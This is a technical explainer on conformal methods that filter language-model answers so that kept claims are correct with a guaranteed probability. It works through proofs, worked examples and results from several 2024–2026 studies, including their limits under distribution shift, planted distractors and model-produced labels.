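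The researchers apply a statistical test to many combinations of these thresholds. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 20%, and there are 100 past examples. A combination with a true failure rate of 20% would fail on 13 or fewer examples 4.7% of the time, and on 14 or fewer 8.0% of the time. With a 5% limit on the chance of wrongly passing a bad combination, the most failures a combination can have and still pass is therefore 13. They test the combinations in a fixed order and stop at the first that does not pass, so that testing many of them does not raise the risk of passing a bad one.

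With 95% probability over the choice of calibration examples, at least 80% of new answer sets contain an acceptable answer. This guarantee is stronger than that of split conformal prediction because it also limits the risk of drawing unrepresentative calibration examples.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's own probabilities produced sets that were, averaged over targets, less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted samples. But some targets can't be met. If 20 attempts yield no acceptable answer for 15% of the questions, no choice of thresholds will bring the failure rate down to 10%.

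A set of answers is also hard for a reader to use. In the paper's X-ray illustration, the set has to include a third report because the first two describe findings that the X-ray does not show. A radiologist could compare the reports with the image, but a patient couldn't, and the guarantee does not indicate which report is acceptable. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, object that such sets are difficult to interpret and act on. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) still builds sets meant to contain at least one correct answer.

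Quach and colleagues also had a way to select individual sentences so that all of them are guaranteed to be correct with a chosen probability. Mohri and Hashimoto later did something similar, but Quach and colleagues defined "correct" loosely. A sentence counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a sentence in the radiologist's report. By that measure, "There is no edema" matches "There is mild edema" because three of the four words appear in the same order.

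### Correctness as membership in a set

Mohri and Hashimoto wanted to give the reader a single text and still use the proof for sets, so they connected the two through entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In their example, someone asks where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The reference entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", so this less specific answer is also correct.

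Now imagine collecting every text that entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky". The collection includes the reference, but also false statements such as "Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky". Mohri and Hashimoto call this the answer's entailment set:

E(answer) = all texts that entail the answer.

An answer is correct exactly when the reference belongs to its entailment set. Conformal prediction can therefore guarantee that an answer is correct in the same way that it guarantees that a list of labels contains the right one. The entailment set would be too large to write out, but only the proof uses it, and the user sees just the answer.

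A less specific answer has a larger entailment set, so it is more likely to be correct. An empty answer makes no claims, so every text entails it and it always counts as correct. A developer can make an answer less specific by replacing claims with vaguer ones, but Mohri and Hashimoto delete claims instead.

The reference can be a set of Wikipedia pages or everything a Google search can find. In practice, a labeller has to judge whether the reference supports each claim, and the guarantee holds for whatever standard the labeller applies. If the labeller accepts a common myth, the filter may leave it in an answer without breaking the guarantee.

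### The algorithm

The developer needs a set of past questions and a function that gives higher scores to claims that are more likely to be true. The procedure then has six steps.

1. The language model answers each past question, and a prompted model splits each answer into claims.
2. The scoring function gives every claim a score.
3. People mark each claim as correct or false.
4. For each question, the software records the highest score that any false claim received. Deleting every claim up to that score would leave only correct ones. If the answer has no false claims, the software records the lowest possible value.
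5. The software sorts the recorded values and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold.
6. When a new question arrives, the model answers it. The software splits and scores the answer and deletes every claim at or below the threshold, and a language model merges the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose a past answer described Lincoln as the 16th president (0.95), a lawyer (0.35) and a native of Idaho (0.40), with the scores in brackets. The birthplace is the only false claim, so the software records 0.40 for this question. A threshold of 0.40 would also delete the true claim that he was a lawyer. The method can't avoid such losses when a false claim scores higher than a true one.

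The steps listed here keep only claims that score above the threshold, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. Mohri and Hashimoto also keep claims that score exactly at the threshold. A tie could then let a false claim through, so they add a little random noise to the scores to prevent ties.

The scores do not have to be probabilities. If the developer squared them all, the threshold would be squared too, and the software would keep the same claims. Overconfidence does no harm as long as the scores still rank true claims above false ones. But this ranking has to hold across questions as well as within each answer, because the same threshold applies to all of them. If false claims about one topic score 0.8 and true claims about another score 0.6, a threshold high enough to remove the false claims will also remove the true ones.

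### The theorem and its proof

Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem has three conditions. The past and new questions, together with their references, must be exchangeable. No two recorded values may be equal. The error rate α must be at least 1/(n + 1). Then

P(every claim left in the new answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

For the proof, let r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ be the recorded values for the past questions, and let r be the highest score of any false claim in the new answer. Nobody knows r, because nobody has checked the new answer. The threshold is the value in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. By exchangeability, r is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so

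P(r ≤ rₖ) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

If r is at or below the threshold, so is the score of every other false claim in the new answer. The software therefore deletes all the false claims, which completes the proof.

If the recorded values are all distinct, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), because rounding up increases k by less than 1. The method then exceeds the target only slightly. But answers without false claims all have the same value, so the probability can exceed this limit. For example, if 78% of a model's answers are fully correct before any claims are deleted, a target of 60% leads the software to delete nothing, and the rate stays at 78%.

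The proof applies to the list of remaining claims. To extend it to the merged text, Mohri and Hashimoto have to assume that merging neither adds nor removes claims. They suggest showing the list next to the text so users can check this. The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions, and it can fail when new questions differ from past ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has nine past answers, with recorded values of 0.10, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.90. A new answer contains four claims, which score 0.95, 0.80, 0.66 and 0.30.

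| Error rate | Position in the ranking | Threshold | Scores of the claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 0.63 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.66 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.71 | 0.95, 0.80 |
| 15% | 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 10 | None | None |

For a 20% error rate, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.71, and two claims remain. For a 10% rate, the threshold is the ninth value, 0.90, and only one claim remains. A 15% rate gives 8.5, which rounds up to 9, so the result is the same as for 10%.

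A 5% error rate would require a tenth value, but there are only nine. The highest past value isn't a strict enough cutoff, because there is a 1 in 10 chance that a false claim in the new answer scores higher. The software therefore has to delete every claim. In general, an error rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is 19 for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate.

With so few examples, a strict threshold can depend on a single label. The value 0.90 is the score of one claim labelled false in a past answer. If that label were wrong and every claim in that answer were true, the highest recorded value would be 0.71, and at a 10% error rate the new answer would keep its second claim.

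The actual error rate also varies a lot from one set of nine examples to another. For a target error rate of 20%, a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives an average of 80% fully correct answers, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A developer who calibrates once and keeps the threshold could easily end up with 70% or 90%.

The 80% applies to whole answers, and a single false claim makes an answer count as wrong. This standard is hard to meet in long answers. If each of ten claims independently had a 95% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct only about 60% of the time.

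### Tests on GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to answer the questions and to split, score and merge the claims. They took 50 questions from each of three datasets: FActScore (requests for biographies), Natural Questions (search queries) and MATH (mathematics problems, where the steps of a solution served as claims). They labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They labelled each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the first two as correct. They finished the labelling before running any experiments.

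To test the guarantee, they randomly split each set of 50 questions into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the share of fully correct answers followed the target closely, with a standard deviation across splits of about 9 percentage points. For splits of this size, the formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives 11 points at a 20% error rate and 7 points at 10%, so the variation is about what the theory predicts. The experiment is a good check of the software but a weak test of exchangeability, because random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable by design, while real users' questions may not be exchangeable with the calibration set.

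How many claims survive depends on the scoring function. Mohri and Hashimoto compared five.

- Random scoring gave each claim a random number.
- Ordinal scoring gave higher scores to claims that came earlier in the answer.
- Confidence scoring asked GPT-4 for a number between 0 and 1.
- Frequency scoring had GPT-4 write five more answers to the question and counted how many of them supported the claim.
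- Oracle scoring used the correct labels. Nobody could do this for a new answer, but it shows the best possible result.

The prompt for confidence scoring mixed up GPT-4's confidence in a fact with how well known the fact is. It described a score of 1 as suitable for obvious facts, such as the earth being round, and 0 as suitable for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as an obscure person's birthday, but GPT-4 might well know an obscure fact. Even so, both confidence and frequency scoring offered a reasonable compromise between correctness and detail, and Mohri and Hashimoto found frequency scoring particularly promising. The table gives approximate results for frequency scoring.

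| Dataset | Fully correct answers before | Fully correct answers after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Natural Questions | 75–78% | 90–93% | A quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The ranges reflect small inconsistencies in the paper. The introduction gives starting figures of 30% for biographies and 78% for Natural Questions, while the results section gives about 25% and 75%. For MATH, the introduction reports an increase from 75% to 95%, but the results section reports a gain of only about 15 points when a tenth of the claims are removed. These differences hardly matter because each dataset has only 50 questions. The gap between 25% and 30% is two or three answers, and the standard error of each starting figure is about 6 points.

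On biographies, at the 80% target, the filter removed about half of the claims from most answers, rather than simply accepting the easy answers and rejecting the hard ones. In GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, it removed his date and place of birth and his three award nominations, but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books on Canadian politics and his university teaching.

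With frequency scoring, a misconception that GPT-4 repeats in all five extra answers gets the highest possible score. The guarantee still holds, because past answers with similar misconceptions raise the threshold. But a higher threshold also deletes more true claims, so users get less information.

Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee, which requires only a certain share of the remaining claims to be correct (70% for biographies, 90% for Natural Questions and 80% for MATH). This only slightly reduced the number of deleted claims. It also makes a safe threshold harder to find, because deleting a true claim can lower the share. For example, if an answer has three true claims and one false one, 75% are correct, but deleting a true claim lowers that to 67%.

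Even with a better language model, the method needs good scores. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied it to GPT-6 Luna, which searched Wikipedia before answering. They scored each claim by how closely it resembled the retrieved passages and how closely those passages matched the search query. With a 95% target, the software kept an average of 43% of the claims in an answer on TriviaQA, 24% on HotpotQA and 11% on Natural Questions. Each calibration set had 30 questions, so a 95% target meant using the highest of the 30 recorded values, and one past answer with a high-scoring unsupported claim could determine how much the software deleted. GPT-6 Luna also labelled the claims, so a "correct" claim here is one the model itself judged to be supported.

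### Merging claims and choosing whole answers

The text that users read comes from the merging step, which the proof does not cover. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, point out that a language model can introduce new false claims when it merges the ones the filter kept. Mohri and Hashimoto prompt GPT-4 to use only the claims provided, but one of their examples shows that this does not always work. GPT-4 was asked to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It wrongly calculated that i⁻²⁵ = i and got 3i. The filter correctly removed the faulty step and the conclusion. The merged text then stated that the sum equals i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which was not in the original answer. This new line is true and leaves the user only one step to complete, but GPT-4 added it without any check.

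Deleting claims can also change what an answer conveys, even when every remaining claim is true. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name and wrote that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. Filtering left only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. A user asking about a different John Estes would no longer see that the name was ambiguous.

Emmenegger and colleagues avoid editing by choosing among complete answers. A language model estimates how likely each claim is to be correct if all the earlier ones are, and the method multiplies these estimates to score the whole answer. An answer whose claims have estimates of 0.95, 0.80, 0.66 and 0.30 scores 0.15, while one with estimates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 scores 0.77. If the threshold is 0.5, only the second answer is eligible. The model can also abstain, so there is always a safe option. The method uses past questions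 to set the threshold that keeps the average error at the chosen level.

In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, this method kept to the target error rate and produced more useful answers than deleting claims did. The advantage was greatest where claims depend heavily on one another, since a proof with a missing step may be of little use. However, the model has to write several answers to each question. The method also favours short answers, because every additional claim with a score below 1 lowers the product.

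## What the guarantee leaves out

With a 10% error rate, conformal factuality guarantees that at least 90% of answers will contain no false claim. The guarantee is an average over all questions, and it no longer holds if users start asking different questions or the developer switches models. The method also counts an empty answer as correct, scores each claim separately and treats the labels on past answers as correct. Researchers have worked on all of these weaknesses since 2024. Some of their fixes come with a proof, while others have only done well in tests.

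### Averages across topics

Suppose 77% of users' questions are about common topics and 23% are about rare ones. If the filtered answers are fully correct 99% of the time on common topics but only 60% of the time on rare ones, the overall rate is 0.77 × 0.99 + 0.23 × 0.60 = 90%, which meets the guarantee. Out of 1,000 answers, about 100 contain a false claim, and 92 of those are about rare topics. Someone who asks only about obscure people gets a false claim in four answers out of ten.

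A single threshold that meets its target on average falls short on topics where false claims tend to score higher than on others. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using 300 texts by Gemma-3 12B in each of eight categories. With one threshold and a target rate of 80%, the actual rate averaged 80% but ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for movies.

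*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* notes that the guarantee can't hold for every single question without further assumptions. Few new questions exactly match a past one, so past examples can't establish how risky a new question is, and only an empty answer is certain to be safe. A guarantee for groups of questions is possible. The simplest method computes a separate threshold for each group, but it requires enough labelled examples in every group and is awkward when groups overlap.

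### Guarantees for chosen groups

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replace the single threshold with a formula that computes one from features of the question and answer, such as topic or length. They fit the formula to the highest score that any false claim received on each past question. For a 10% error rate, the penalty in fitting is 0.9 times the difference between the threshold and that score if the threshold is too low, and 0.1 times the difference if it is too high.

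These costs lead to the right threshold. Raising the threshold slightly adds 0.1 units of cost for every recorded value below it and saves 0.9 for every value above it. The two balance when nine times as many values lie below as above, which puts 90% of them below. If the features include membership of a group, the fit can move the threshold for that group alone, so the same balance has to hold within the group. The new question has no recorded value yet, so the method includes it in the fit with a hypothetical one and finds the highest value that would still fall at or below its own fitted threshold. With a small random adjustment, this gives

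P(no false claim left | question is in group G) = 1 − α

for every group the developer listed in advance. If the only feature is a constant, the method reduces to that of Mohri and Hashimoto.

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people, measuring each person's fame by visits to their Wikipedia page. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with fame. The fitted thresholds kept it close to the target at every level of fame by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. But the scores separated true claims from false ones so poorly that the researchers let each biography keep up to three false claims. When they allowed none and still tried to keep most of the text, they could rarely guarantee more than a 50% probability that a biography was free of false claims.

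Better scores would reduce these losses, so Cherian and colleagues also learn weights for combining several scores. On medical questions, they used agreement with repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model assigned to the token "T" when labelling the claim true or false. They worked out how to calculate the effect of the weights on the threshold, so training can directly increase the number of claims kept. With a 90% target, the learned combination kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for agreement alone. The guarantee still holds because they learn the weights from one set of questions and set the thresholds using another.

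### An error rate that depends on the question

Even 39% is a small part of an answer. Cherian and colleagues therefore let the guaranteed probability vary with the question and report it to the user. For each medical question, they chose a probability that should keep at least 70% of the claims. At 90%, the ordinary filter deleted almost all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Their filter lowered the probability to 63% and kept nearly all of the answer, although it also benefited from learned scores.

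The reported probability expresses confidence in the whole answer, so it has to be calibrated. The method can guarantee calibration within bands chosen in advance. For example, among answers on a given topic with reported probabilities between 70% and 75%, the share without false claims should match the average reported probability. In tests, reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and roughly matched the actual share of answers without false claims.

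This guarantee requires the developer to include the bands among the features. Without them, the proof only shows that the average reported probability equals the average success rate, which would hold even if the software assigned the probabilities at random. In a simulation with no such features, Cherian and colleagues found no correlation between the reported and actual rates. The software also never reports less than 50%, so on the hardest questions it has to delete more than 30% of the claims.

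### Adaptive thresholds in 2026

A developer may not know which groups matter. Rubashevskii and colleagues avoid listing them by training a small neural network to predict a suitable threshold from a numerical representation of the question's wording. Their scores measure uncertainty, so the filter keeps low-scoring claims. They divide each claim's score by the predicted threshold, then apply ordinary conformal prediction to the results. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for a question about a painting and 0.5 for one about a movie, and the calibrated limit for the divided scores is 0.9. The filter then keeps claims with scores up to 0.18 for the painting and 0.45 for the movie.

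The table gives the share of fully correct answers for Gemma-3 12B at a target of 80%. The last two columns come from methods that require the category of each question.

| Category | One threshold | Predicted thresholds | Separate threshold per category | Method of Cherian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
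| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 79% | 82% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Average distance from 80% | 6.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Average share of claims removed | 83% | 82% | 82% | 89% |

Without using the category labels, the predicted thresholds did almost as well as separate thresholds for each category, though their results varied more between random splits of the data. But the proof covers only the average over all questions. Because it holds however bad the network's predictions are, it gives no guarantee for questions about artworks.

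All four methods removed more than 80% of the claims, although only about 14% were false. The best score Rubashevskii and colleagues found for identifying false claims was only moderately better than random. Adaptive thresholds distribute deletions more fairly between categories, but they can't make up for weak scores.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs* applies fitted thresholds to sets of sampled answers, each meant to contain at least one correct answer. On grade-school mathematics with a 95% target, a single threshold met the target overall but reached only 79.9% in the worst of five difficulty groups. Fitted thresholds raised this to 88.5% and cut the average set from 4.7 answers to 2.4. The 88.5% was only slightly better than the result of always showing just the top-ranked answer, which gave 86.5% in the worst group and 96.4% overall. The gain was larger on trivia with a 70%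 target, where the worst group reached 62.8% with fitted thresholds, 55.9% with the top-ranked answer alone and 49.3% with a single threshold.

Part of the shortfall comes from shortening each set after applying the threshold, since the theorem covers only the full set. On trivia questions with an 80% target, the shortened sets contained a correct answer 76.2% of the time. A version that kept the full set and used a slightly more permissive threshold reached 80.1%.

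### When new questions differ from past ones

If the share of rare topics in the earlier example rises from 23% to 50%, the overall rate falls from 90% to about 80%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. A guarantee of 90% in each group would prevent this, because any mixture of the two groups would also have a rate of 90%. Cherian and colleagues prove a general version of this for any change in the mix of questions that their chosen features can describe. The proof does not cover a change in how often the model is wrong about the same kind of question.

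Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the model changes. They used 601 requests for biographies, about 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 search queries, each given to the model with a reference text. Models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, ranging from 135 million to 120 billion parameters, wrote or scored the answers. GPT-5 nano also wrote or scored answers, and it split, merged and labelled the claims.

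The first robustness test used a filter calibrated on 50 GPT-4 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment to filter answers from Qwen3-4B. For comparison, the filter was also calibrated on 50 questions answered by Qwen3-4B itself. With the GPT-4 data, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. With some entailment scores, which measure whether the reference text supports a claim, the filter still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims. This advantage weakened after a switch to Llama 3.2 3B.

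The new model may not explain the whole drop. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims by hand and counted subjective ones as correct, whereas GPT-5 nano was told to mark ambiguous claims as false, so the test answers were judged more strictly than the calibration answers. With only 50 calibration examples, chance alone can also shift the actual rate by about 4 percentage points at a 90% target. But a developer who reuses an old calibration set faces the same problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that the calibration data must come from the same model and scoring method that users will get.

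In a second, harsher test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones. A language model altered a true claim to resemble a plausible hallucination, then judged whether it might have written the result itself, and tried again if not. The share of fully correct answers fell sharply as the number of false claims rose, and in mathematics it dropped quickly even at 10%.

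A few distractors do so much damage because a filter must catch all of them for an answer to be fully correct. If an answer has ten true claims, a distractor rate of 10% adds one false claim and a rate of 50% adds five. A filter that catches each distractor with a probability of 80% would leave at most 80% of answers fully correct at the 10% rate. At the 50% rate, at most 33% would be fully correct if the filter caught or missed each distractor independently. The test is deliberately adversarial, since ordinary changes in users' questions would not put a convincing falsehood in every answer. It is a better guide to what might happen if someone planted false information in the documents the model relies on.

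Chen and colleagues then added distractors to the calibration data too. When the test answers contained 25% distractors, calibrating with 10% did not restore the target rate. Calibrating with 25% did, but it made the threshold so strict that many more answers ended up empty. A developer also wouldn't know the right percentage in advance, and guessing too high would lead to even more deletion.

According to Rubashevskii and colleagues, Zhexiao Lin and colleagues (2026) instead give more weight to past examples that resemble the new question. This can help only if the calibration set contains such examples.

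### Empty and insufficient answers

Because an empty answer contains no false claims, a filter could meet any target by deleting everything. To expose this, Chen and colleagues report the non-empty rate, which is the share of answers with at least one claim left, and the share of those non-empty answers that are fully correct. The usual factuality figure combines the two:

factuality = (1 − non-empty rate) + non-empty rate × correctness of non-empty answers.

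The table shows how correct the non-empty answers have to be for a filter to reach 95% overall.

| Non-empty answers | Correctness needed among them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |

A user who sees text already knows that the answer is not empty, so the figure in the last column is the relevant one. The guarantee sets no lower limit on that figure.

A non-empty answer may still be useless. If someone asks when a bridge opened, the filter might leave only the name of the river. Chen and colleagues call a response sufficiently correct if it contains enough correct information to work out the answer. They used GPT-5 nano to assess this by comparing the response with the reference text. They also calculate a conditional version that counts only questions where the response was sufficient before filtering. If 80 of 100 responses are sufficient before filtering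 and 40 afterwards, sufficient correctness is 40% and the conditional version is 50%.

At a 95% target, the conditional figure was at least as high as the plain one for every model. The formulas guarantee this, because both figures have the same numerator and the conditional one has a denominator that is never larger. The result therefore can't support Chen and colleagues' interpretation that filtering largely preserves useful content. How far the conditional figure falls below 100% shows how much the filter destroys.

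They also found that all the scoring methods kept few true claims at high targets. Larger language models did not reliably produce better scores. On the biographies, a small entailment model did at least as well as the language models it was compared with, and it needed about a thirtieth as much computation as gpt-oss-20b for a text of the same length. In mathematics, the language models' confidence scores kept more true claims.

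A filter can only delete content, so any new information has to be added before filtering. Giving the models a reference text before they answered made their responses more complete in every test. On biographies of lesser-known people, Qwen3-4B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when all three had a reference text.

Emmenegger and colleagues, who choose among complete answers instead of deleting claims, make abstention an explicit option. In their experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 answers to each question. Before any filtering, the method gives abstention a probability of 10% and divides the other 90% equally among the answers. It then rules out answers that score below the threshold and rescales what is left. If 10 answers survive and 2 of them contain a false claim, the risk of an error is

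(0.9 × 2/20) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 10/20) = 16%,

and the chance of abstaining is 0.1/0.55 = 18%. If only one answer survives, the chance of abstaining rises to 69%, and if none does, the method always abstains. It therefore abstains mostly on hard questions and leaves answers to easier ones complete.

A stricter threshold can raise the risk. If it removes 5 of the 8 correct answers in this example and neither of the wrong ones, the risk rises from 16% to 28%. The proof fails if the risk can rise this way, so for each past question the method uses the highest risk found at a given threshold or any stricter one. The researchers found that this caution had little downside in practice.

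GPT-5.4 rated how useful the answers were. On mathematics problems, deletion left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. With the new method, which chooses whole answers, the surviving solutions became more complete as the target rose. On biographies, deletion scored higher when refusals were included, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut text above a refusal. The biographies that the new method provided were also slightly less likely to be fully correct than those left by deletion. More of the new method's successes were abstentions, which count as correct.

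### Claims that depend on each other

Most steps in a proof rely on earlier ones, whereas a reader of a biography can accept a person's birthplace without knowing their profession. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational starts by assuming that it equals a fraction p/q. It follows that p² = 2q², so p² is even. If a filter deletes p² = 2q² and keeps the claim that p² is even, every remaining claim may be true, but the reader can't see why p² is even.

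Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced coherent factuality, which *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes and extends. The method represents a language model's solution as a graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. It keeps a claim only if that claim and everything it relies on pass the threshold. For each past solution, the software records the most permissive threshold for which the remaining claims are correct and properly supported, both at that threshold and at every stricter one. The rest of the procedure is ordinary conformal prediction, so the guarantee now covers the whole chain of reasoning.

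A low score early in a chain of reasoning can cause every later step to be removed. Suppose the equation scores 0.6, "p² is even" scores 0.9 and "p is even" scores 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the equation is removed, and so are the other two steps because they depend on it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues reduce this problem by combining each claim's score with the median score of the claims that depend on it. If both parts count equally, the equation's score becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.725, and all three steps remain. They treat later steps that the model repeats consistently as evidence for the step they depend on.

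At targets above 90%, these hand-designed scores still removed up to 60% of the true claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues instead learn the scores by training on a smooth approximation of the whole procedure. In this approximation, a claim's chance of being kept falls gradually as the claims it depends on become more doubtful. After training, they return to the exact procedure, so the guarantee still applies. The learned scores kept up to 141% more true claims on one set of mathematics problems and up to 61% more on a mixed set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Large percentage gains are easier to achieve where the old method kept very few claims.

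The guarantee also needs a suitable graph. For the mathematics problems, GPT-5 mini wrote the solutions as graphs, and two people with a strong background in mathematics checked the dependencies. Having people check every new answer this way would be impractical. If the graph is missing an arrow, the filter can delete a step but keep another that relies on it.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, try to replace a faulty step instead of deleting it. Their system checks each step as the model writes it and generates a different one if the step violates a physical law. They report 50.1% accuracy on a physics benchmark, compared with 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1. This is weak evidence that the repair works, because the difference is only 0.3 points and the paper gives two different scores for GPT-4 on the same benchmark.

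### Which repairs come with a proof

All the proofs in this table assume that past and new questions are exchangeable, though Cherian and colleagues allow for certain changes in the mix of questions.

| Repair | What the proof covers | What only tests support |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds fitted to chosen features | The error rate in every group listed in advance | How many claims survive |
| Error rate that varies with the question | Match between reported and actual rates in chosen bands | That most answers keep 70% of their claims |
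| Thresholds predicted from the question's wording | The error rate averaged over all questions | Similar rates across categories |
| Fitted thresholds for sets of answers | A correct answer in the full set, for chosen features | Results for shortened sets |
| Coherent factuality | The error rate for whole chains, given a suitable graph | How good a graph written by a model is |
| Choosing among complete answers | The average error when choosing from a fixed number of samples | That the answers are more useful |
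| Adding distractors to the calibration data | The error rate if new answers contain the same kind and share of distractors | Protection when the share is unknown, which failed if developers guessed too low |

The proof by Emmenegger and colleagues applies when the software writes 20 answers and picks from those 20. For a faster method that draws directly from the model's full range of possible answers, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of calibration samples grows.

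### Labels from another model

Like the original guarantee, these proofs guarantee only that answers will pass the labeller's check, and in most of these experiments the labeller was a language model. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write the medical answers and then label its own claims by comparing them with reference answers. Language models had written some of those reference answers, and only 201 questions had physicians' answers set aside as a gold standard. For Chen and colleagues' mathematics problems, GPT-5 nano wrote both the reference texts and the labels.

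Chen and colleagues checked GPT-5 nano's labels on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one graduate student on 76.5% of the claims and with another on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on only 73.0%. The model was therefore about as good a labeller as a student, but the students' disagreement is a problem for any guarantee about whole answers. If their disagreements were independent across claims, they would agree on every claim in only 21% of answers with five claims, so it's hard to say what "95% correct" means.

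If the labeller accepts false claims, the guarantee overstates how many answers are correct. Suppose 90% of filtered answers pass the check, each has five claims, and 2% of the accepted claims are false. If the errors are independent, only about 81% of the answers are fully correct. If the labeller rejects true claims, the answers stay safe but become shorter. Under the same assumption, wrongly rejecting 5% of true claims would mark at least one claim as false in about 40% of flawless ten-claim answers. If that claim has a high score, it would push the threshold up.

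Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgements on 40 claims and found that most of its errors were of this safer kind. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.898. A sample of 40 is too small to estimate how often GPT-4o accepts false claims, the rate that matters most for the guarantee.

The most dangerous mistakes are those the writer and the labeller share, because a misconception can then get both a high score and a "correct" label. An independent reference text reduces this risk. Emmenegger and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label claims in biographies written by Llama 3.3 70B, and gave it the Wikipedia article on each person.

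Human labels would be better, but fixing the other weaknesses requires more labels, which makes human labelling more expensive. Mohri and Hashimoto could label 50 answers per dataset themselves because they needed only one threshold. Guaranteeing a 5% error rate requires at least 19 labelled answers in each group, or 152 for eight separate groups, and stable results require far more. Cherian and colleagues needed thousands of biographies to test their guarantees for groups, and they used machine labels because human ones would have cost too much. A developer who changes models also has to collect labels for the new model's answers.

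## Giving a vaguer answer instead of a hedged or a shortened one

When a filter deletes a doubtful claim, it also removes whatever part of the claim was right. A model may not know the year a bridge opened but still be fairly sure of the decade. It could write "in the 1960s" instead of hedging the year, deleting it or declining to answer. The vaguer answer is more likely to be true than a specific year.

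### Four responses to the same doubt

Suppose the model's calibrated probabilities are 0.5 for 1961, 0.3 for 1962, 0.1 for 1963 and 0.1 for all other years combined. The table compares the possible responses with an unhedged "1961".

| Response | Chance of being true | What the reader learns | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1961" | 50% | The likeliest year | That there is any doubt |
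| "1961, but I'm only 50% sure" | 50% for the year | The likeliest year and how doubtful it is | Whether the true year is probably close to 1961 |
| Date deleted from a longer answer | No date given | The rest of the answer | That the model had a date in mind |
| "I don't know" | No date given | That the model is unsure | That the model could rule out most years |
| "1961 or 1962" | 80% | Two candidates | Which is likelier, and that both may be wrong |
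| "1961 to 1963" | 90% | Three candidates | Which is likeliest, and that all may be wrong |

If the user asked only for the year, deleting the date leaves no answer, which is the same as abstaining. Hedging helps only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong, and unprompted hedges are only weakly related to errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but three-quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge.

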